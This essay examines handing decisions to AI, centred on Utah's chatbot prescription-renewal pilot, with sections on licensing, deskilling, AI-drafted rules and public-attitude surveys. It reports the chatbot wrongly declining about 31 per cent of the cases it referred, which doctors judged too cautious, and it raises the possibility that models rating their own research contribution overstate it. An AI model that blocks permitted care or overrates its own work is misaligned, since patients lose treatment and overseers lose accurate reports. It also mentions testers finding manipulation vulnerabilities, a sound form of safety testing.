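People also delegate to avoid blame, sometimes when they would have decided correctly themselves. The sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin defended independent courts partly because a king could point to them when a necessary decision was unpopular. American presidents get similar protection from the Federal Reserve, which sets monetary policy without their approval. Judges and central bankers can take this blame because they can explain their decisions and have reputations to lose. If a minister blames a computer, the public has nobody to question unless someone else is accountable for its decision.

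### Which part of a professional's work moves

The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis classifies the problem and treatment applies a remedy. Inference is the reasoning that leads from diagnosis to treatment when the connection isn't obvious. A doctor whose patient tests positive for a bacterial throat infection needs hardly any inference to choose an antibiotic. She needs much more to treat a patient with both heart failure and kidney disease, because a drug that relieves one can worsen the other. Abbott thought a profession easily loses work that involves little inference, since outsiders can learn to do it.

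Prescription renewals look like work of that kind. A doctor has already diagnosed the illness and chosen the drug, and often renews the prescription without seeing the patient again. In January 2026, Utah began letting a chatbot from the company Doctronic handle some renewals. The company's proposal describes a routine refill as a "lower risk patient encounter".

Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, disagrees. He told the Associated Press (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that when he sees people after six months, their medical situation has often changed. For example, a blood thinner that was safe in spring can be dangerous by autumn if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. In Abbott's terms, Smith thinks a renewal includes a new diagnosis, even if the answer is usually the same as before. He and the company could both be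 right about different patients, but separating the routine renewals from the others is also a diagnostic task, and in Utah the chatbot does that too.

### The Utah pilot

A 2024 Utah law allows the state's AI office to waive rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI products. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), signed in October 2025, gives Doctronic twelve months and lets it ask for one extension of up to a year.

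A patient proves her identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The chatbot then asks how well the drug is working and whether the patient has any side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses or blood tests due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It should pass anything complicated or contradictory to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one.

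The list covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, and the company left out injections. Several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, have since come off the list because of safety concerns. The chatbot may not start a new treatment or change a dose.

Human review is supposed to decrease in three phases:

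| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

On the five-level scale, the first phase is at level 3, because no refill is issued until a doctor approves it. From the second phase, the system is close to level 5. A doctor who finds a mistake can still stop the rest of a 90-day supply, but the patient may already have taken some of it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase with even less review, in which the company would check only 10 per cent of cases.

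About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. When the system declined to renew and passed a case on for clinical reasons, doctors thought it was right in 69 per cent of cases and too cautious in 31 per cent.

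These figures are encouraging, but the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review. The doctors also judged each case on the information the chatbot had collected, a weakness that a different reviewer may not do much to fix. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom of internal bleeding, the doctor reading the file would probably miss it too. Amin and colleagues modelled this overlap problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the patient's existing health records, and compares the chatbot's information with what doctors usually have when they renew a prescription.

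The first phase is also too small to detect rare harms. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000. The chance that it makes none among the first 250 is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. Over all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the chance is still about 29 per cent. In the third phase, doctors who sample 10 per cent of renewals would review only about one in ten of the remaining mistakes.

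The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system had found vulnerabilities, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Some evidence was anecdotal, such as praise for a service that works at night and in several languages.

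The case for the pilot therefore still depends largely on need. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also mentions cost as a barrier to renewal. Someone who can't get an appointment may stop taking a drug that controls her blood pressure. For her, the alternative to the chatbot may be no renewal at all, so comparing the chatbot with a careful doctor understates its benefit.

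Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the state should have demanded data on renewals before allowing the service to open. Doctronic had a study of 500 telehealth consultations, in which its top diagnosis matched the doctor's about four times in five. But company scientists wrote the study, it had no independent review, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective.

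How cautious to make the system is one of the pilot's most important decisions, yet it could pass almost unnoticed. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it too cautious. This would spare some patients a needless delay, but it would probably also let through more patients who should have seen a doctor. How many avoided delays would justify one such mistake is a value judgment, and it would apply to every later patient. The state can modify or cancel the pilot, but the agreement sets no pass marks for its benchmarks, which include how often doctors agree with the system.

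### What a human expert owes

Patients already hand over decisions when they trust a doctor, usually without being able to check her reasoning. This is fairly safe because she has a licence, a duty of care and an obligation to put their interests first. A system that takes over her decisions does not automatically have any of these.

A licence lets the state check a person's training in advance and later take away her right to practise. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the state's AI prescription pilot only after it had begun. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot at once. They argued that overseeing refills is a task for licensed practitioners, as KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports. The state refused the next day. According to the Utah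 Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal, and the board's role was only advisory. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce the law against unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic kept to the agreement, but it didn't give the chatbot a licence. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license medical AI. An ordinary medical licence would suit software badly. A doctor's abilities stay much the same from one month to the next, but a company can replace its model overnight, and a regulator would need to test the new version. On the other hand, when a company fixes a fault in its software, the fix reaches every patient, which is faster than correcting a thousand doctors.

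A doctor's duty of care requires treating patients as a reasonably competent doctor would, and a patient harmed by a doctor's failure to do so can sue. Utah's agreement does not change patients' legal remedies. But courts have not yet settled whether the company behind a system has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, as the health law scholar Michelle Mello explains in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but insurance helps an injured patient only if she has a valid claim.

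The agreement also protects doctors. The licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the system handled, provided she had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. This makes her less likely to end up in Elish's "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for something she hardly controlled. It also means that the doctor named on a prescription may have little reason to worry about it.

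Loyalty is harder to write into a contract. Doctors and lawyers must put their clients' interests ahead of their own, and a lawyer who secretly worked for both sides could lose her licence. Utah's agreement covers part of this duty by forbidding Doctronic to sell patients' data or use it for advertising. But Doctronic also sells video visits with its own doctors for $39 each. A company that sells both prescription renewals and visits could gain by sending too many patients to its doctors, or by approving too many renewals to attract customers. Human doctors who charge for each visit also have a conflict of interest, because they earn more if patients have to come back for every renewal. Supporters of medical AI suspect that such interests explain much of the profession's resistance.

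Patients may also lose the benefit of having one person who knows their whole case. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told the board that individual doctors couldn't opt out, because the choice belonged to the patient. So the doctor who wrote the original prescription can't stop the chatbot from renewing it. This respects the patient's right to choose, but she may not realize she has failed to tell the chatbot about something that worries her doctor.

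### Illinois and California

Two other states have reserved clinical decisions for people. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and from conducting therapy with clients. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and to draft treatment plans that the therapist reviews and approves, but not to detect a client's emotions or mental state. The law reserves inference, diagnosis and treatment for the therapist, and makes no exception for systems that outperform therapists.

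Weizenbaum would have approved of the law, since he thought therapy depended on a human relationship. But the law doesn't increase the number of therapists. A person on a six-month waiting list may turn to a general chatbot not advertised as therapy, or to the self-help materials that the law exempts. She could then have less protection than a supervised AI service might have given her.

Under California's rule for health insurers, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. An insurer can still let a program approve a scan by itself. The German rule depends on whether an official decision involves discretion, but California's depends on which way the decision goes. This makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer some money, while a wrong refusal can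 leave a patient with an untreated tumour. The insurer also saves money by refusing, so without the rule it would have an incentive to make its program strict.

The weak point is that the professional may not review the case properly. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals that a computer had flagged, though Cigna disputed this account. California requires the professional to consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which nobody can do in a second. An inspector would have to check how long reviewers spend on each file to know whether they comply.

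### Keeping up the skill

Experts who hand over part of their work may get worse at it. Sokol and colleagues argue that many tools sold as decision support give doctors ready-made conclusions, which compete with their judgment and erode the value of their expertise. Their argument is about design, and they did not measure whether doctors lost skill.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. If doctors did lose skill, the loss matters most when the system is unavailable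 or wrong, because that is when a hospital relies on the doctor as a safeguard.

Renewals carry a similar risk. Oskowitz hopes that AI will take over many routine tasks so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients. Doctors might then have more time for difficult cases. But young doctors learn what an ordinary recovery looks like partly by seeing hundreds of them, so a hospital that automates those visits will need another way to teach it.

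### Defined tasks and priorities in AI research

AI companies have begun to hand over parts of their own professional work. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said that "people still set our research priorities". A person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

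Anthropic, which tries to measure the change directly, reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, so "led" suggests more independence than was measured. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led what, so any tendency of the models to overrate their part would have raised the figure. The figure doesn't measure who made the important choices, since a system could lead a quarter of the projects without having chosen any of them.

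Setting priorities differs from carrying out tasks much as setting a rule differs from applying it, but in practice tasks and priorities can overlap. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* distinguishes the formal authority to approve a decision from the influence of whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence the approver sees. A research director who picks three projects from a list of ten has set the priorities, but if a system wrote the list after discarding ninety other ideas, the system made most of the selection. The director could check that selection with little effort by asking to see some of the discarded ideas.

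### Setting a rule and applying it

After a council sets the speed limit outside a school, somebody still has to decide how far over it a car must be before a camera system issues a fine. If 20,000 cars pass each day, with 5 per cent of them more than 3 km/h over the limit and 1 per cent more than 8 km/h over, a 3 km/h margin produces 1,000 fines a day and an 8 km/h margin produces 200. A police officer used to make this choice at the roadside, and could also let off a father rushing a sick child to hospital.

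Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and use their own discretion. In a screen-level one, officials still handle cases, but a computer structures what they enter and largely determines the result. In a system-level one, the software decides ordinary cases, and the remaining staff mostly design the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion moves from the caseworkers to the designers who translate the law into software.

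Suppose the law gives a larger grant to students who live away from home. A designer has to turn "away from home" into something a computer can check, and may choose the address in the population register. A student who has left after a family quarrel and is sleeping on friends' sofas is still registered at her parents' address, so she gets the smaller grant. A caseworker could have believed her, but the designer, who probably never thought about her, has in effect already decided her case and every similar one. Germany's ban on fully automating discretionary decisions doesn't solve this, because a law that gives officials no discretion can still contain words that somebody must translate into code.

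Moving discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the software has some advantages. One caseworker may believe the student while another sends her away, perhaps because of her accent, but the software treats everyone with the same registered facts alike. A mistake in the software is also in one place, where a court or a journalist can find it and the agency can correct it for everyone. But the agency has to publish how the software works and keep somebody who can make exceptions. Voters and members of parliament can't object to a definition they have never seen, and the designer who chose it may work for a contractor.

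Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that elected officials sometimes refuse to hand a decision to people who know more, because voters elected them to make it. That is a reason for the council to set the camera's margin itself, even if an engineer would choose a better one, though the council doesn't have to look at each fine.

### Diella and AI-drafted rules

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. Its task was to take over decisions on public contracts and free them from corruption. Diella had begun that January as a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people get official documents.

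The appointment changed less than the title of minister suggested. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person remained legally answerable. Rama said that contract decisions would move to Diella step by step, but by the end of 2025 the government had not announced any contract awarded by Diella. In October he promised 83 more assistants for his party's members of parliament, which would take notes on debates and suggest replies, and so would advise rather than decide.

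Even a fully working Diella would deal with only part of the problem. Nobody can bribe a program, but an official can write the requirements of a tender so that only his cousin's company meets them, and the program would then correctly choose that company. Someone could also influence the people who configure the program. In December 2025 a court put the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest during an investigation into whether they had rigged some of the agency's own tenders. The allegations didn't concern Diella, but they show why Bovens and Zouridis wanted people to pay attention to whoever builds the system.

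The United States has tried using AI at an earlier stage, to write the rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The department's top lawyer said the rules didn't need to be perfect, just "good enough".

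Much of a regulation's text is standard, and an agency that uses a model to draft it can replace an outdated safety rule sooner. Officials still decide whether to adopt the draft. But drafting involves many small decisions, such as which vehicles count as commercial or how many hours a driver must rest. If the model writes in ten hours and nobody asks why, it has in practice set the rule for the country's truck drivers.

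American law provides some protection. An agency must usually publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its choice, and a court can strike down a rule the agency can't justify. An official who adopted ten hours because it was in the draft would have to find a better reason. This protection depends on people having time to read the proposals. If the department can draft a rule in a day and publishes five times as many, the drivers' union may not be able to answer them all with the same few lawyers.

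## How people themselves sort decisions

Agencies seldom ask American truck drivers whether a machine should write the rules on their rest, but psychologists and marketing researchers have asked the public many questions of that kind. On average, people sort decisions much as the three groups do, accepting machines most readily for factual and routine matters and least readily for moral and emotional ones. But individuals differ widely, and they often accept or reject machines for reasons that have little to do with the type of decision, such as distrust of the people who would otherwise make it.

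### The early experiments

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen a formula make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it still forecast better than they did. They called this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite for a range of estimates and forecasts. People relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Logg and colleagues measured reliance by the weight on advice:

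(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 70 kg, sees an estimate of 80 kg and changes her answer to 76. She has moved 6 of the 10 kilograms towards the advice, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.6. If people who think the same estimate came from another person move only to 74, they gave it a weight of 0.4, and the difference is due only to where people think the estimate came from.

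Collins reports in *Algorithm aversion* that this preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. An expert's reluctance to leave a forecast to an algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to whether the algorithm should make it.

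*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) offered a way to reconcile the two results. Across four online experiments with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000, people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for tasks that seemed objective.

The researchers could also change how objective a task seemed. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the work, describes two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One only mentioned the algorithm, while the other added that, according to studies, objective and quantifiable data were the best way to choose whom to date. People were more likely to click on the second advertisement. The added claim made some people readier to consult a machine about a highly emotional decision, though it did not improve the advice.

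Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) reports nine studies of moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to machines making these decisions, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. They still objected when the decision turned out well, so a better record would probably not have satisfied them. Limiting the machine to advice seemed to reduce the aversion, but removing it altogether was hard.

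### Capability and personal treatment

Most of this research predates chatbots such as ChatGPT, and its results are mixed. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants to look for a common explanation. They proposed that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and see no need to treat the case individually. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise.

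Fraud detection usually meets both conditions, since few customers want a bank to take a personal interest in their card payments. For most people, therapy meets neither. Medical diagnosis is harder to place because it is a question of fact, but many patients resist medical AI for fear that it will overlook whatever is unusual about them. A patient with this fear may want accuracy in her own case, and a hospital could try to reassure her with evidence from patients like her. That evidence won't help if she wants someone to take an interest in her.

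In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to evaluate answers to economic questions, some objective and some subjective. Participants received different information about whether a person or an algorithm had written each answer, and they did not systematically favour the human ones. However, rating an answer does not commit anyone to acting on it, and someone can admire a machine's argument for higher taxes while still wanting elected officials to set tax rates.

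### Everyday tasks

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults about tasks in nine areas of life, with five tasks in each area. Each participant saw one randomly chosen task per area and rated how much of it they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), if the system could do the whole task.

| Area of life | Mean answer (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
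| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Participants were by far the least willing to hand mental health over to AI, which fits the view that people should keep emotional decisions. In 31.8 per cent of answers about mental health, they wanted AI to do nothing at all. The rest of the ranking follows a less clear pattern. Participants were most willing to hand over travel, even though choosing a holiday depends on taste. They also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. For personal finance, 18.7 per cent of answers were "none" and 17 per cent were "the entire amount".

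Trust predicted the answers better than anything else the researchers measured. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with an increase of about 0.47 on the automation scale, after adjusting for the area of life and other factors. A two-point difference in trust therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.95, slightly more than the gap between travel and mental health. The survey can't show that trust came first, since people who like the idea of handing a task over may convince themselves to trust the machine.

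Participants also rated how far each task affected their long-term well-being or identity, and how far it affected people they cared about. Neither rating predicted how much they wanted to automate after the researchers adjusted for the other factors. This counts against the idea that people keep decisions because they are personally meaningful. But the adjustment may have hidden part of the effect if people distrust AI on the tasks that matter most to them. Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, a concern similar to Mill's, did predict wanting slightly less automation.

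Participants who wanted at least some automation then described in their own words how the AI should do the task. About two-thirds of the usable answers asked for help or collaboration, nearly half asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and a quarter asked for both. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues interpret such answers as a general wish for bounded autonomy, where the machine does much of the work and the person keeps the final decision. But only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly mentioned review, approval or final authority. Some people may have taken these for granted because the question didn't ask about them, but the survey gives only modest support for a general wish to keep the final decision.

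### Software developers and other workers

The evidence that people want sign-off is stronger at work. Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI involved. The researchers then placed 1,535 answers from 448 developers on the five-level scale, according to the highest level the developer would tolerate. In 74 per cent of the answers, the developer wanted at least the right to approve the AI's work before it took effect. In 10 per cent, AI could go ahead unless the developer stopped it, and in 16 per cent it could work alone.

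The typical developer let AI produce work subject to approval when the task was writing code, testing it or running the systems it depends on, but accepted only suggestions for design and for dealing with people. Mentoring was one of the tasks developers often wanted to keep entirely. They allowed AI the most freedom in testing and reviewing code, perhaps because checking is already part of that work.

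The researchers then looked for what predicted a refusal. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. Those who identified with the task were less willing to let AI decide without their approval, while those who found it demanding were more willing. The effects are modest. If 60 per cent of developers would let AI produce the work on a task (odds of 1.5), the odds for those who feel one standard deviation more accountable are 0.82 times as high, or 1.23, which is 55 per cent. If 26 per cent would let AI decide without their approval, the share falls to between 21 and 22 per cent among developers who identify with the task one standard deviation more strongly.

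Accountability may matter equally for who acts and who decides, and so may identity, because the plausible ranges for each factor's two effects overlap so much. For accountability, the ranges are 0.70 to 0.98 for acting and 0.76 to 1.09 for deciding. Accountability seemed to lower the odds of letting AI decide, multiplying them by 0.91, but this could be due to chance.

The kind of task, developers' feelings about it and their measured traits together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they accepted. Adding stable differences between developers raised this to 49 per cent. So two developers may differ more over the same task than one developer does between two different tasks, and a company that sorted tasks perfectly by type would still overrule many of its staff.

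Shao and colleagues (2025) covered far more occupations in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. They asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 of their tasks, and asked AI experts how much human involvement each task needed. Workers welcomed automation for about 46 per cent of the tasks. They most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI, and on nearly half the tasks they wanted more human control than the experts thought technically necessary.

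An expert on AI can judge whether a system could do a task as described, but the worker may know about parts of the task that the description leaves out. The chairman of Utah's licensing board thought this was true of prescription renewals. The worker may also be protecting her job or a part of it she enjoys. These interests are legitimate, but her employer can meet them in other ways, such as giving her more interesting work or promising not to dismiss her.

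### Enforcing moral rules and making moral decisions

People who object to machines making moral decisions may be more willing to let them enforce moral rules that people have already made. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) tested this in five experiments in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* In one, participants read about a shoe company that had either an AI or an executive check that its factories met ethical standards. Those who read about the AI were slightly more willing to buy the shoes (4.88 versus 4.53 on a seven-point scale). The gap was larger for a bank, which participants rated about a point higher overall when it used an AI.

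The researchers' explanation is that people suspect humans of ulterior motives. In the bank experiment, participants rated the human's ulterior motives at 4.36 out of 7 and the AI's at 3.02. But they had read that the bank paid its executives according to profit, so the human had an obvious reason to cheat. The experiment therefore compared a machine with a person who had a conflict of interest. An honest outside inspector might have done as well as the AI.

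A further experiment failed to confirm the explanation. Some participants read that the agent, human or AI, had previously put money before ethics. If suspicion of humans explains the AI's advantage, giving both agents an equally bad record should have removed it. People became much less willing to buy the shoes from either agent, but the AI kept the same small lead of about 0.3 points. Participants still thought the human had worse motives, so Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that this belief is too deeply held for one sentence to change. They may be right, but the lead could also have another cause.

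The last experiment compared the two moral roles directly. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to say whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, with 100 entirely in favour of the AI. The average answer was 46.89 for applying labour standards that the company had already adopted, and 34.47 for deciding what the standards should be. People therefore found AI more suitable for enforcing rules than for making them, which is close to the division between applying a policy and setting one. Both averages are below 50, so on average people preferred the human in both roles. Answers varied so widely, however, that many people must have put the slider near one end or the other.

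Participants gave different reasons for the two roles. About a third of those asked about enforcing rules mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent of those asked about making rules. Just over half of the rule-making group thought moral questions needed a human.

They are only partly right about the AI's motives. A program has no financial motive, but the company that buys it may, and can set it to overlook problems that would be expensive to notice. Giving the decision to the program can make such a choice harder to see, as with the margin on speed cameras or the level of caution in Utah's prescription chatbot.

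Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, looked for the same suspicion in personal decisions. They gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 factual, emotional and moral situations, such as finding out when someone invented the light bulb, wondering whether one is attractive, or wanting revenge. For each situation, the students chose a chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide. They chose adults 35 per cent of the time and chatbots 28 per cent. The researchers then sorted the situations into three clusters based on these choices. Students chose chatbots 73.8 per cent of the time in one cluster, which was mostly factual, and mainly chose adults and peers in the other two. The students did sort these decisions much as the three groups would.

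The claim in the paper's title is less secure. In three situations that the researchers examined closely, all ones where chatbots were the favourite, students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose a chatbot. They were also more likely to belong to the group that chose chatbots most often across all 30 situations. The model that predicted membership of this group scored 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but it also used other facts about the students, such as their socioeconomic level. The models for the three situations scored only between 0.54 and 0.63. The researchers report much higher figures for these on another measure, but even random guessing scores well on that measure when most people give the same answer. With only 55 students, the study does not establish the link, though it is reasonable to test it again.

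Some of the resistance to moral machines may come from the advice people expect from them. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett report four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants distrusted utilitarian advisers, who recommend whatever does the most good overall even if it means sacrificing someone, and they expected machines to advise this way. A patient could therefore distrust a hospital's chatbot before it had recommended anything.

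People may also care how a machine reasons, even when the answer is equally reliable. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between equally accurate systems for 16 uses. One reasoned like a thoughtful person, one explained itself but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one could not explain itself. A clear majority chose the human-like system for five uses, including advice on moral dilemmas, allocating medical resources, deciding on bail and choosing military targets. Many had no preference when the task was forecasting the weather or scheduling meetings. The wording probably made the human-like system more appealing, since it was described as "thoughtful" and "informed" while an alternative was described as "foreign". Every option was a machine, so the survey does not show whether people would want a machine to make bail decisions at all.

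### Insurance, jobs, mortgages and prison

The survey by Bosri and colleagues did offer a human alternative. Before asking participants to trade accuracy against fairness, the researchers had each of them consider one type of decision and rate how acceptable it was for people to make it and for an automated system to make it. These are the shares who found each at least somewhat acceptable:

| Decision | Made by people | Automated | Difference |
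|---|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% | 31.5 points |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% | 26.3 points |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | 12.8 points |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% | 1 point |

Acceptance of human and automated decisions differed most for jobs. If people reserved decisions for humans according to how much moral judgment they involve, the difference should have been largest for prison sentences. Automated sentencing was the least popular of the automated options, as expected, but fewer than half of the participants accepted human sentencing either.

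The scenarios may explain this. In all four, a company made the decision, and either its employees or another company's software assessed the risk. Few Americans would want a company employee, even a humane one, to help decide how long someone stays in prison. A survey that asked about a judge might have found a much stronger preference for people over software. The result for insurance may have a similar cause, because some participants thought that employees under pressure to meet quotas would treat customers unfairly.

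Participants gave much the same arguments as the theorists. Those who favoured people said that a human could recognise borderline cases, such as a young immigrant with no credit history, or notice that someone had changed. Those who favoured machines said that a program had no bad moods and no relatives who had been victims of crime. Some thought it could not be racist, though others pointed out that it might learn discrimination from past decisions. In the prison scenario, participants from minority groups found the automated system somewhat less acceptable than others did. The difference was barely statistically significant and was one of several the researchers checked, so it may be due to chance.

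### What people say and what they do

Nearly all of these results come from people imagining decisions, such as those about mortgages and prison sentences, that did not actually affect them. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, while 12.4 per cent used experiments within surveys. More than a quarter studied the United States, and most of the others also covered Western countries.

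The samples also lean towards people who like AI. Wheeler and colleagues accepted only participants who had already used it, and 61.9 per cent of them had a positive attitude to it. By contrast, half of American adults in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which they cite, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Choudhuri and colleagues excluded developers with no AI experience, and only 14.9 per cent of the people they contacted replied. Both surveys probably overstate how much the wider public would hand over to AI. Their rankings of tasks may be more reliable, since enthusiasts and sceptics could agree that AI is better suited to tasks involving travel than to those involving grief.

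Records of actual use avoid some of these problems but raise others. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort a large sample of messages from ordinary accounts. More than 70 per cent were unrelated to work. About half asked for information or advice, and about 40 per cent asked ChatGPT to do something, such as draft an e-mail, so by this measure people use it more as an adviser than as a delegate. That fits what they say in surveys. Only 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, which also seems to fit the surveys.

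However, people were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by the middle of 2025, so even the 1.9 per cent about matters such as marriage and grief came to nearly 48 million a day. The messages also don't show who made the decision. A woman who asks whether to leave her husband may want one more opinion or may do whatever the answer suggests, and her message could be the same in either case.

Records from software development come closer to measuring delegation. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported how people used Claude Code, its programming agent, which can ask permission before each step or go ahead without asking. New users let it go ahead without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for several hundred sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving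 each step (level 3) to watching and stepping in (level 4).

This doesn't quite contradict the finding that most of the Microsoft developers wanted to approve AI's work, since a programmer can let an agent take fifty steps unsupervised and still read the finished code before using it. But it does suggest that people who want to approve everything may stop wanting to after months of use. Neither study shows whether people gave up approval because they had come to trust the agent or because they were tired of approving each step. Choudhuri and colleagues also found that developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, but this may be because people who welcome autonomy use AI more.

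### What a preference can justify

When a decision mainly affects the person making it, such as the choice of a holiday, Mill's argument makes her preference about who decides nearly conclusive. Her preference carries less weight when the decision mainly affects others. A majority of the public may want human judges to set bail without a program's help, but the people who would go to jail needlessly are mostly not the people who answer surveys. A legislature can learn from a survey what voters will accept, which matters in a democracy, but not whether a defendant has been treated justly.

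Many preferences also depend on a factual belief, and lose their force if the belief is wrong. If a patient refuses a program because she thinks it misses more cancers than a doctor does, the hospital should show her the figures before it treats her refusal as final. If a shopper trusts an AI inspector because she thinks machines have no motives, she should know who configured it. A preference that remains once the belief is corrected deserves more respect. Bigman and Gray's participants objected even when the outcome was good, so many seem to have wanted something other than accuracy. Like Weizenbaum, they may have wanted a decision-maker who could understand what was at stake.

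Huq suspected that people want human decisions partly out of habit, and the dating advertisement shows how easily a seller can change such preferences. This is a reason not to base a permanent boundary between human and machine decisions on today's surveys, and an equally good reason not to move the boundary whenever people become more relaxed about machines, because they may have no human alternative left.

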